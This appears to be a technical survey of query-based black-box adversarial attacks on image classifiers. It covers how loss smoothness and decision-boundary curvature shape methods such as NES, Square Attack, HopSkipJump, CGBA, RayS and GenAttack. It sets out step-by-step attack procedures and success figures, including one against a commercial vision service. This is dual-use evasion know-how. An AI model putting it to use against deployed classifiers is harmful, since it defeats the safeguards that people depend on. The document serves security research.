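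Smoothness helps because it lets these poor estimates add up to a better one. The median attack made about 231 of them. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient if the gradient stays the same throughout, but if it changes direction at every step, the earlier estimates are of little use because each describes a different gradient. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the success of the NES attack varied between networks, and suggests this is "probably" because non-smooth networks make the attack's estimates unstable.

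### Reusing earlier gradients

An attack can succeed with a crude estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a white-box attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest. A single step of 0.05 per pixel value still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

The same paper proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. A smooth function gives the attacker some of that knowledge, because the gradient changes by at most Ls after a step of length s. If Ls is less than 44% of the gradient's length, the cosine between the old and new gradients is at least 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues measured a typical cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients along the paths of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

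Their bandit attack exploits this by carrying a running estimate v from one step to the next:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Query the image after a small move along each guess.
3. Shift v towards the guess that did more to raise the classifier's loss.
4. Move the image along v, and repeat.

Each update takes two queries because the attack doesn't have to estimate the gradient from scratch. A second version also assumes that the gradient is similar at neighbouring pixels, so it divides the image into square tiles and estimates one value per colour channel for each tile.

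Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries for each. The query counts below are averages over the images on which NES succeeded:

| Attack | Failures, L-infinity | Queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, reusing gradients | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
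| Bandit, reusing gradients and using tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Reusing gradients, which relies on the scores changing smoothly from one step to the next, saved 30% of the queries in the L-infinity attack and 18% in the L2 attack. Using tiles to reduce the number of unknowns then saved a further 42% and 59% respectively, more than reusing gradients did.

### Random search needs only comparisons

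Random search follows the standard loop of proposing a change and keeping it if F falls. It doesn't estimate a gradient, because it needs only the sign of the difference in F, which Javeri and colleagues call the one-step improvement signal.

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is one of the simplest versions. It starts with a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as the individual pixel values. Each round, it picks one at random and tries a fixed step along it. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged. Each round takes one or two queries.

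Square Attack makes larger changes. In the L-infinity version, where ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel value, Andriushchenko and colleagues begin by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which adds or subtracts ε in every colour channel. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
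3. Query the new image, and keep the change only if F has fallen.
4. Make the squares smaller according to a fixed schedule.

On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a budget of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels wide to 3. With ε = 0.05, a typical proposal moves the image an L2 distance of about 6 at the start and 0.4 at the end.

Smoothness helps random search because repeating an accepted step is likely to make further progress. Suppose a step of length r lowers F by Δ, and the attacker repeats it. The slope at each point of the second step differs by at most Lr from the slope at the matching point of the first, so the second step lowers F by at least Δ − Lr². With r = 0.1, Δ = 0.02 and L = 1, that is at least 0.01. With L = 100, Lr² is 1, so the second step may not lower F at all.

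Smoothness also limits how much a step in one direction changes the effect of a later step in another. If the attack accepts a change a and later a change b, the effect of b on F can differ by at most L‖a‖‖b‖ from what it would have been without a. Both attacks depend on this limit because they accumulate changes without retesting the old ones. Every accepted change remains useful if F is linear, but if F is very rough, a later change can cancel the benefit of an earlier one, even though the attack never accepts a change that raises F overall.

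Random search often tolerates more roughness than gradient estimation because it moves only to points it has already queried. In the example where F changes by 0.1t − 50t², a probe at 0.01 gives a slope of −0.4. An attacker who then takes a shorter step of 0.001 raises F slightly. A random search that tested the point at 0.01 would move there and lower F by 0.004.

Random search also ignores the size of each change in score, so replacing F with tanh(1000F) affects it only where rounding makes different scores equal. NES weights each direction by the change in score, so a few directions that reach the steep part of the tanh would dominate its average.

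Not every random search is this robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier on which gradient masking misleads the standard white-box attack. With changes limited to an L2 norm of 2.5, Square Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, the bandit attack to 32.4% and SimBA only to 75.8%. SimBA's changes are small and at right angles to one another, so a later change can't undo an earlier bad one. A random search's success therefore depends on the size and type of the changes it proposes as well as its rule for accepting them.

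The shape of the changes has a large effect even on an ordinary network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries, but 339 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random instead of grouping them into squares. Their explanation is that the network's first layer applies filters to small patches of pixels, and a square covers more complete patches than any other shape with the same area.

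The choice of score matters too. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), the margin function implicitly guides Square Attack towards the nearest decision boundary. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on that of its closest rival, so a search that uses it lacks this guidance and drifts.

### Smoothness depends on the direction of the change

The constant L measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which an attacker may never probe. Suppose F contains the term 2.5(x₁ − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two neighbouring pixels. The term's second derivative is 5 along either pixel alone and 10 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally. If both pixels rise by the same amount, the term stays constant and the second derivative is zero. L is 10 whichever coordinates the attacker uses, but this term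 adds no curvature to a search that always changes both pixels by the same amount.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) provides directions of this kind for whole images. It represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the image, so adding one changes the values of neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount.

Tran, Lu and Zhang compared DCT directions with single-pixel directions on four classifiers in *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses* (ECCV 2022). For each classifier, they computed the loss along 100 short lines near each of 50 images and fitted a parabola to the loss along each line. The parabolas predicted the loss well along DCT directions, but along single-pixel directions the loss had sharp turns that a parabola couldn't fit.

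They explain the difference with a small one-dimensional network. A filter with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ multiplies three neighbouring inputs and adds the results. The sums pass through ReLU units, and a pooling unit then keeps the larger of two neighbouring outputs. If the attacker changes one input, the slope of the pooled output can only be 0, w₁ or w₂, depending on which output is kept. With the sharpening filter (−1, 5, −1), the slope can jump from −1 to 5 when the pooling unit switches outputs. If the attacker instead adds a low-frequency wave, the inputs at both filter positions change by almost the same amounts, so the slope barely changes at a switch.

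Tran and colleagues' formula for the largest jump along a wave omits the case where the ReLU unit switches off and the slope drops to zero. Including this case makes the largest jump bigger but doesn't reverse the conclusion. For a signal of 1,000 inputs and the sharpening filter, the jump is at most about 0.13, compared with 6 for a single input.

The total bending along a wave can be large, because the wave affects every filter position and many units can switch. But it consists of many small changes in slope instead of a few large ones, so it can look like a smooth curve, as with the chain of short straight segments in the previous section. This would also explain why a parabola fits better than a straight line.

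Tran and colleagues used these parabolas to improve on SimBA. Their attack, BABIES, picks a low-frequency direction and queries a step of length ε on either side of the current image. If either step lowers the loss, it moves there. If neither does, SimBA would discard both queries, but BABIES fits a parabola through the three known values and moves to its lowest point. Let ℓ₋, ℓ₀ and ℓ₊ be the losses at −ε, 0 and +ε. The lowest point is at

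−(ε/2) × (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) / (ℓ₊ − 2ℓ₀ + ℓ₋)

The printed formula is missing its initial minus sign, and without it the attack would move the wrong way. With ε = 2 and losses of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.66, the fitted curve is lowest at −0.5, where the predicted loss is 0.5975. BABIES uses this predicted value in its next comparison instead of querying the new point, so a bad fit can also cause errors in later steps.

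An earlier version of the method, *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness* (2021), allows a direct comparison with SimBA. The same researchers ran both attacks along DCT directions, and the only difference between them was the use of fitted curves. The results for targeted attacks were:

| Classifier | SimBA: average queries | SimBA: success | BABIES: average queries | BABIES: success |
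|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, CIFAR-10 | 251 | 89.5% | 172 | 91.7% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 414 | 80.6% | 297 | 93.9% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16,419 | 90.0% | 12,856 | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8,761 | 95.5% | 6,115 | 100% |

The 2021 paper also tried curve fitting in pixel coordinates on one example image. The average fitting error was about ten times larger than in DCT coordinates. Curve fitting made the loss fall faster along DCT directions but slower along pixel directions. Although it comes from a single image, this is unusually direct evidence that smoothness helps a search, because the network, the image and the boundary distance were the same in both cases. Low-frequency directions have other advantages, such as the steeper average slope that *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports, but a steeper slope wouldn't explain why curve fitting helped in DCT coordinates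 and hurt in pixel coordinates.

In the later paper, Tran and colleagues found that BABIES beat other attacks by the most when the classifier was adversarially trained. On ImageNet, its success rate was at least 18 percentage points above the next best attack in three of four tests. They suggest that the losses of these classifiers are closer to parabolas. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, BABIES's untargeted results were about the same as Square Attack's. BABIES also removed the top three labels from 82% of 50 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, using an average of 205 queries per success.

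### Score-based attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still use the same ideas. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses NES, the bandit attack, SimBA and Square Attack as interchangeable components. It also includes SignHunter. SignHunter guesses the sign of each gradient entry by flipping large blocks of signs, then smaller ones, and keeping the flips that help.

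*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient estimation with a search along the boundary. The attack first follows estimated gradients until the classifier makes a mistake, then finds the boundary by binary search. At the boundary, it adds low-frequency noise to the image and weights each noise pattern by the resulting margin. The weighted sum estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack then follows a semicircular path to a boundary point closer to the original image, and repeats.

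In untargeted tests on a ResNet-50 with L2 changes of up to 1, this attack succeeded on 29.2% of images after 1,000 queries, and Square Attack on 26.5%. After 10,000 queries, the rates were 76.8% and 58.1%. When the limit was 4, both succeeded on about 99% of images after 10,000 queries. Estimated gradients therefore helped most when the attacker had many queries but could change the image only slightly. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), an attack that searches a blurred version of the function found much smaller changes than Square Attack but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

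Other researchers have tried to get more information from each query. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that reducing the random variation in gradient estimates cut the number of iterations by a factor of 5.92 in an attack on a small MNIST network. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) also estimates curvature and reuses old queries, and its method needed fewer iterations than competing methods on MNIST. Reusing old queries helps only if the function near them resembles the function near the current point. These experiments show that attacks can exploit whatever smoothness a network has, but because they all compare different algorithms on the same networks, they don't measure how much harder an attack becomes when the network is rougher.

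### Why a convergence bound doesn't prove that rough functions are hard to attack

Theorists often express the benefit of smoothness as a bound on the number of steps a search needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove one for a variant of Square Attack. After T steps, the smallest expected gradient length among the points visited is at most

(2 / (γB√T)) × (D + γ²CL/2)

Here D is the expected total fall in F, γ sets the step size, and B and C are constants that depend on how the attack draws its random changes. With the best choice of γ, the bound is proportional to √(DL/T). If L is 100 times larger and D stays the same, the attack needs 100 times as many steps for the same guarantee.

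This upper bound limits how badly the search can do on any function with a given L, though the search may do better on a particular function. The rippled function has an L of 100, but each downward step of 0.1 in a random search lowers F by 0.1, give or take 0.0002. Multiplying all the scores by 100 also multiplies L by 100, but random search accepts the same steps as before.

The theorem also guarantees only that the search reaches a small gradient, not that it finds a misclassification. On the plateau of the tanh(1000F) classifier, the gradient is almost zero before the attack begins, so the search satisfies the guarantee without moving closer to a misclassification. The proof also covers a search with no limit on perturbation size and a sampling rule that gives every pixel in the square an independent sign. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, an attack using that rule needed 153 queries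 on average, compared with 73 for the actual attack.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, about attacks that can change an image only within a limited set of directions. Suppose these directions capture a fraction α of the gradient's length ‖g‖, and the attacker may move a distance ε. By taking a step no longer than α‖g‖/L, the attacker keeps at least half of the fall that a straight line would predict. The attack therefore succeeds whenever

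F(x)/‖g‖ ≤ the smaller of αε/2 and α²‖g‖/(2L)

This helps explain why SimBA can succeed on over 98% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 input numbers. A random set of 1,665 directions typically captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, so on a linear function the attacker would need a change only about ten times longer than the shortest possible one. The theorem covers fewer images when L is large, but an attack may still succeed on the others.

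To prove that roughness protects a classifier, theorists would need a lower bound, meaning a minimum number of queries that every algorithm needs. Even that bound would usually apply to the hardest function with a given L, and a trained network may take far fewer queries. The lack of an upper bound doesn't imply safety either. ReLU networks have no finite L, so the theorem above doesn't cover them, yet Square Attack breaks them with a few dozen queries. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops search methods for functions that needn't have a finite M, and tests these methods by attacking an image classifier.

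## Why does a flat boundary help an attacker who sees only labels?

A label-only attacker can't measure the slope of the margin function F, but can still work out which way the decision boundary faces. Queries around a boundary point return both labels, and if the boundary is flat there, a plane separates the two. The attacker can then estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, from which side each query fell on.

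The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses flatness only to choose its step size. It is a random walk that starts from a misclassified image. Each step first moves sideways, in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and then moves slightly closer to the original. The attack keeps the step only if the result is still misclassified. When sideways moves are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should stay misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps if far fewer do.

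### How HopSkipJump estimates the normal

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, also learns from the replies that the Boundary Attack throws away. In its untargeted L2 version, it mixes noise into the image until the classifier gets it wrong, then repeats four steps:

1. Query the midpoint of the line between the misclassified image and the original, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until that interval is tiny. The misclassified end is the boundary point.
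2. Draw random directions u of length one and query the point at distance δ along each. Record +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Subtract the average reply from every reply, multiply each direction by the result, and add them up. The sum points roughly along the normal, into the misclassified region.
4. Move along that direction. The first step tried is the distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the iteration, and the attack halves it until the new point is misclassified.

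The next bisection usually ends at a boundary point closer to the original. For a small colour image with 3,072 input numbers, each bisection takes 18 queries. The attack uses 100 random directions in the first iteration and 100√t in iteration t.

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary. Multiplying it by its label ensures that its small component along the normal points the right way. When many labelled directions are summed, these components add up, while the components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel. On a flat boundary, the sum of 100 labelled directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true normal. An attacker who could also see how much F changed along each direction would get about 0.18, so the labels alone provide most of the useful information.

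The proof assumes that F has a finite gradient-Lipschitz constant L near the boundary point. Under that assumption, Chen and colleagues show that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇F‖²)

where d is the number of dimensions. The ratio L/‖∇F‖ is an upper limit on the boundary curvature. If this ratio times δ is 0.0001 and d is 3,072, the cosine is at least 0.89. If it is 0.001, the bound is below −1 and guarantees nothing. The factor d² is why HopSkipJump sets its probe radius δ to the current distance from the original divided by d.

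In tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. With the same numbers of queries, the Boundary Attack reached 36.86 and 2.71. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the number of queries an attack needs depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary, but they didn't vary smoothness separately in their experiments.

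### How many labels does a curved boundary change?

Suppose the correct class occupies a ball of radius 1/κ, so that its boundary has curvature κ in every direction. The attacker stands on the surface and queries points at distance δ. With a flat boundary, a query returns the correct class whenever u has a negative component along the outward normal. With the sphere, that component must be below −κδ/2, because the surface bends away beneath the probes. In d dimensions the component is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The share of labels that differ from the flat case is therefore about

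Φ(κδ√d/2) − 1/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the values for d = 3,072. Its last two columns compare the number of queries needed for an equally accurate normal with the number needed on a flat boundary.

| κδ | Labels that differ | Queries that return the correct class | Queries needed, with step 3's subtraction | Queries needed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
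| 0.01 | 11% | 39% | 1.03 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.03 | 30% | 20% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | nearly 50% | 0.3% | 24 times | about 2,200 times |

When κδ is 0.01, 11% of labels change, but the estimate barely gets worse because the changed labels all belong to directions almost parallel to the boundary, which contribute least to the sum. When κδ is 0.1, almost every query returns the wrong class. A batch of 100 queries then has about a three in four chance of containing no correct reply, in which case the attacker learns nothing from it.

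HopSkipJump's error bound doesn't account for the extra queries that curvature requires. On a spherical boundary, which curves equally in every sideways direction, the expected estimate still points exactly along the normal. But at κδ = 0.1 it is only 2% as long as on a flat boundary, so random error overwhelms it unless the attacker sends many more queries. A score-based attacker can cancel the effect of constant curvature by querying on both sides of a point, as ZOO does. This doesn't help a label-only attacker, because the two queries usually return the same label and their contributions to the estimate cancel.

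In practice, the size of κδ depends mostly on the probe radius δ. If the boundary point is at distance 1, HopSkipJump's δ is about 0.0003, so κδ reaches 0.01 only if the curvature is about 31. If the boundary is a sphere around the correct class, its curvature at the point nearest to the original can't exceed 1, and a curvature of 1 would change about 0.4% of the labels. Broad curvature therefore does almost no harm to HopSkipJump, and roughness at very short distances is the bigger problem.

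A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round away such short probes, though, because each one changes a typical pixel value by about 0.000006. If the attacker instead changes every pixel value by one 8-bit step, δ is about 0.22, and a curvature of 0.46 is enough to make κδ = 0.1.

Very short probes also fail when bisection stops slightly off the boundary. Rahmati and colleagues sent 1,000 queries around one boundary point of an image classifier, using random noise of different sizes. With very small noise, no query returned the correct class, because the point was slightly on the wrong side. No query returned it with very large noise either, much as expected from the sphere. They therefore choose a noise size in between, at which the two labels are about equally common.

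### Positive and negative curvature can cancel

On a curved boundary, each principal curvature shifts the dividing line between the labels in proportion to the square of the probe's component in that direction. A random probe spreads its length almost evenly over thousands of directions, so the total shift depends mainly on the mean curvature. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined, and these partly cancel in the mean. A sphere's curvatures all have the same sign, so it is close to the worst case.

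Suppose half of the curvatures are κ and the other half are −κ. Their mean is zero, so curvature affects a probe's label only through the small random imbalance in how the probe divides its length between the two halves. When κδ = 0.1, only about 2% of labels differ from the flat case, compared with nearly 50% for the sphere. Curvatures on real boundaries won't cancel this neatly, but low mean curvature is enough for estimating a normal from random probes, even if the boundary bends sharply in some directions.

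The next step of an attack is more sensitive to curvature. Once the attacker has a normal to the boundary, they move in a particular plane, and nothing cancels the curvature in that plane.

### Moving along the boundary: GeoDA and CGBA

GeoDA, the attack by Rahmati and colleagues, treats the boundary as a plane. The shortest path from a point to a plane runs along the plane's normal, so GeoDA estimates the normal at a boundary point, then searches from the original image in that direction until the label changes. This gives a new boundary point, and the attack repeats from there.

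If the boundary were a plane and the estimated normal were exact, one round would be enough. For curved boundaries, Rahmati and colleagues prove that the distance converges to the true boundary distance r if κr < 1 and the attacker has unlimited queries. The gap between the two distances eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round.

A ball-shaped misclassified region shows where the condition comes from. Suppose its nearest point is at distance 1 from the image. If the ball has radius 2, then κr = 0.5. When the angle at the ball's centre between the current boundary point and the nearest one is small, each round halves it, so the excess distance falls to about a quarter. If the radius is 0.5, then κr = 2 and the angle grows instead. An attacker who starts 10 degrees from the nearest point lands 21 degrees away on the other side, and the next search misses the ball, even if the attacker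 knows the exact normal.

With a limited query budget, GeoDA sends fewer queries in early rounds, when a poor estimate of the boundary's normal can still produce a large improvement. Rahmati and colleagues derive a schedule in which the number of queries per round grows by a constant factor, about 1.4 at their chosen setting.

*CGBA*, by Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, avoids missing the misclassified region by searching along a semicircle. The semicircle's diameter is the line from the original image to the current boundary point, and the estimated normal determines its plane. One end of the arc is correctly classified and the other is misclassified, so bisection along the arc always finds a crossing, however curved the boundary is. Every point on the arc is also at least as close to the original image as the current boundary point is.

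The semicircle works especially well when the boundary is flat. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so the arc meets a flat boundary exactly at the closest point in the search plane. This is true even if the estimated normal is wrong, although a bad estimate gives a less useful plane.

If the misclassified region is narrow, the arc leaves it after a small turn, and a turn of 10 degrees reduces the distance by only 1.5%. The variant CGBA-H therefore tries turning by half the angle towards the normal, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, until it finds a misclassified point on the arc. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image, which can cut much deeper into the region.

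Reza and colleagues compared these attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 images or pairs of images. The table shows median L2 distances:

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 2.49 | 64.27 | 17.68 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 2.71 | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 1.58 | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.86 | 78.99 | 17.26 |
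| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 0.91 | 56.01 | 9.47 |

SurFree also follows a semicircle, but it picks the plane at random instead of using queries to estimate the boundary's normal. CGBA's result after 10,000 queries is little more than half of SurFree's, which suggests that estimating the normal is worth the queries. The two attacks also differ in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normal.

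CGBA-H did much better than CGBA in targeted attacks, and the two were close in untargeted ones. Reza and colleagues plotted slices of the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones curved around narrow regions. They also suggest that CGBA-H's early lead in some untargeted attacks arises because the boundary appears more curved when the boundary point is still far from the image. This matches GeoDA's condition, which depends on curvature multiplied by distance.

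Attackers can also estimate the normal more accurately by probing fewer dimensions. CGBA usually uses low-frequency patterns, which reduce the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 9,408. In a test on 100 images with 1,000 queries, its median distance was 5.29 with this reduction and 10.49 with a much weaker one. Reducing the dimensions further helped slightly at 1,000 queries but hurt at 10,000, where the best patterns probably lay outside the smaller set. SurFree, which doesn't estimate the normal, gained nothing from a reduction as strong as CGBA's.

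### RayS needs no normal

RayS is an L-infinity attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, so it searches over patterns of plus and minus signs. As *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes it, RayS starts with all plus signs and finds the boundary in that direction by bisection. It then splits the list of pixel values into two equal blocks and flips the signs in one block at a time, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. After trying every block, RayS halves the block size and continues.

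RayS doesn't need a flat boundary around any one point because it compares whole distances to the boundary. When r is 0.031, flipping half the signs in the perturbation of a small colour image moves the image an L2 distance of about 2.4, more than 7,000 times HopSkipJump's probe radius in the example above. Tiny ripples in the boundary therefore barely affect RayS. But it still depends on smoothness at larger scales because, like score-based random search, it keeps earlier changes without retesting them.

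Targeted attacks have a different limit, because the attacker must find a direction that reaches the target class before refining it. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *GuidedRay* that RayS gives no consistent advantage over other targeted attacks. They tested sign patterns on an ImageNet classifier by moving along each one and checking for the target class. Patterns based on an image of the target class reached it in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for patterns based on a random image from another class.

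The GuidedRay attack generates varied patterns from images of the target class, tests each with one query, and passes a successful one to RayS. Local flatness doesn't help during this first stage, because the attacker hasn't yet found the boundary. GuidedRay had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared at every main query budget from 500 to 5,000, on three datasets.

### Estimating curvature from labels

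Sun adapted CGBA to measure boundary curvature without access to the network. CGBA's semicircular search moves from one boundary point to another in a known plane. Sun assumes that the boundary between them is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, and each has a point closest to the original image. These closest points form a curve, and the attacker bisects along it to find where the label changes. That location identifies one circle and therefore one curvature.

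The printed formula sets the distance between the image and the first boundary point to 1, so its result is curvature multiplied by distance, the quantity that matters for GeoDA's convergence. To compare classifiers, Sun groups the estimates by the boundary point's L2 distance from the image.

For the main comparison, Sun ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of images per classifier. At distances between 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the estimate was −0.63 for an ordinary network and between −1.64 and −3.32 for seven adversarially trained ones. If these are natural logarithms, as the size of the largest values implies, the robust networks' boundaries were about 3 to 15 times flatter. On ImageNet, at distances between 30 and 40, the average was 3.24 for the ordinary network and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three robust ones, whose boundaries were about 11 to 22 times flatter on the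 same assumption.

Sun concludes that lower curvature goes with greater robustness. The gap between ordinary and robust networks supports this, but the pattern is much less clear among the robust networks. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest accuracy under L2 attacks, 83.68%, had a curvature score of −3.12, while one with 78.80% accuracy had a lower score of −3.32. Three of the networks trained against L-infinity attacks had accuracies of 54.92%, 57.14% and 59.64%, and the least robust of them had the flattest boundary.

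Grouping by distance also mixes different stages of an attack. A boundary point at distance 1.5 may be many times farther than the nearest one in an ordinary network, but almost the nearest in a robust network. Sun's estimates for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network fall from 1.17 at distances between 3 and 4 to −1.66 at distances below 1, so part of the gap may come from comparing an early stage with a late one.

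The estimates also vary with the attack's settings. In a test on the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, raising the initial number of queries used to estimate the normal from 10 to 40 lowered the average logarithm from 1.79 to 1.49, because a more accurate normal leads the attack to a plane where the boundary is flatter. With 30 initial queries, CGBA's standard setting, this test gave 1.51, but the main comparison gave −0.63. Sun doesn't explain this difference, which is about as large as the gap between ordinary and robust networks.

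Sun also warns against using curvature to predict how fast an attack will progress. Untargeted boundaries had lower estimated curvature than targeted ones at every distance tested, and most attacks also converge faster when untargeted. Lower curvature therefore went with easier attacks in this comparison, but with greater robustness in the comparison involving adversarial training. Distance may explain both results, because adversarial training usually moves the boundary farther away as well as flattening it, while an untargeted attacker can choose the nearest of many boundaries.

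### When curvature offers a shortcut

A flat boundary gives an attacker a reliable normal but limits what the attacker can gain by following that normal. Suppose an attacker has reached a boundary point at distance 1 from the image, and the line back to the image meets the boundary at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, this is already the closest point. If the boundary is a circle of radius 0.8 that passes through the same point and surrounds the image, the closest point is on the far side of the circle, 0.6 from the image.

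The attacker can't detect this shortcut from the normal, which is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised HopSkipJump with exact gradients converges to a point where the line and the normal coincide, but such a point isn't always the nearest one. On this circle, small errors in the normal would help, because each round of GeoDA would multiply a small deviation by 1.25 and gradually move the attacker towards the near side. An attacker therefore benefits from a boundary that is flat at the probe radius but curves towards the image over longer distances.

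Sun's CDBA attack tried to exploit such bends by moving to the closest point on the estimated circle. In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pairs, the setting with the most curved boundaries, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 62.78. This was less than 2% better than the 63.91 that CGBA-H reached without estimating curvature.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) makes the stronger claim that higher curvature along the path of its attack, DPAttack, speeds up progress, especially early in the attack. DPAttack builds on RayS. It chooses its first sign pattern from the frequencies present in the image, then flips runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign, instead of equal blocks that cut across them. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DPAttack shrank the perturbation faster than ADBA, an earlier improvement on RayS, and its path passed through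 regions of higher average curvature.

The measurements don't establish that, because they describe the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary. DPAttack also differs from ADBA in its starting point and its search. The paper's own comparison of starting patterns shows only a weak connection between curvature and distance to the boundary. Gaussian noise and random coloured squares had almost the same average curvature (58,736 and 58,308), but the L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.363 along the first and 0.091 along the second.

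How curved a boundary appears also depends on the directions the attacker searches. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) moved CGBA's semicircle into the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs it. They search among these lists, decode the result, and subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original image. They then add only this difference to the original image. Their two attacks, LGC and LGC-H, correspond to CGBA and CGBA-H.

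In pixel space, the version for curved boundaries usually does better in targeted attacks. In latent space, however, plain LGC had a smaller average distance than LGC-H in all 24 main targeted comparisons. This would make sense if targeted boundaries were less narrow in latent coordinates, but Khine and colleagues didn't measure their curvature. The result also depends on the autoencoder. With a different one, LGC-H had the smaller average distance at every budget, although LGC still had the smaller median.

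Their large advantage over CGBA should be interpreted with more caution. On a ResNet-50, they report a median targeted distance of 74.10 for CGBA after 10,000 queries, whereas Reza and colleagues reported 17.26. The two papers' results for HopSkipJump are much closer, at 18.18 and 17.68, which suggests a problem with the CGBA runs. Their results for CGBA against a vision transformer are also roughly similar, so the comparison on that model is more reliable. LGC reached a median targeted distance of 5.63 there, compared with 8.29 for CGBA, but CGBA did better in untargeted attacks, with 1.40 compared with 2.88 for LGC.

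## How does smoothness affect a genetic algorithm's search?

The attacks described so far improve one altered image at a time. A genetic algorithm works on several at once, called the population, and assigns each a fitness, a number the algorithm is designed to raise. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The algorithm picks parents, favoring those with high fitness, makes altered copies and mixtures of them, and chooses the next population from the results. Each pass is called a generation.

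Although a genetic algorithm never computes a gradient, it relies on smoothness because choosing fit parents helps only if their children tend to be fit too.

### How GenAttack works

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm for targeted score-based attacks. The attacker chooses a target class and an L-infinity limit δ, and the attack then runs as follows:

1. Create N starting images by adding random noise to the original, with each number's change drawn evenly from −δ to δ.
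2. Query every image and calculate its fitness.
3. Stop if the classifier assigns the fittest image to the target class. Otherwise, copy that image unchanged into the next generation, a rule called elitism.
4. For each remaining place in the next generation, draw two parents at random, with fitter images more likely to be drawn.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
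6. Mutate the child. Each number has a probability ρ of receiving a random change between −αδ and αδ. Cut back any number that now differs from the original by more than δ, and return to step 2 once the generation is full.

If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, then

fitness = log p − log(1 − p)

Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the fitness from −4.6 to −3.9, so the fitness reflects progress long before the classifier is close to predicting the target class. In step 4, an image's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(fitness/τ), where τ is a temperature that the attacker sets. When τ is low, most parents come from the fittest images.

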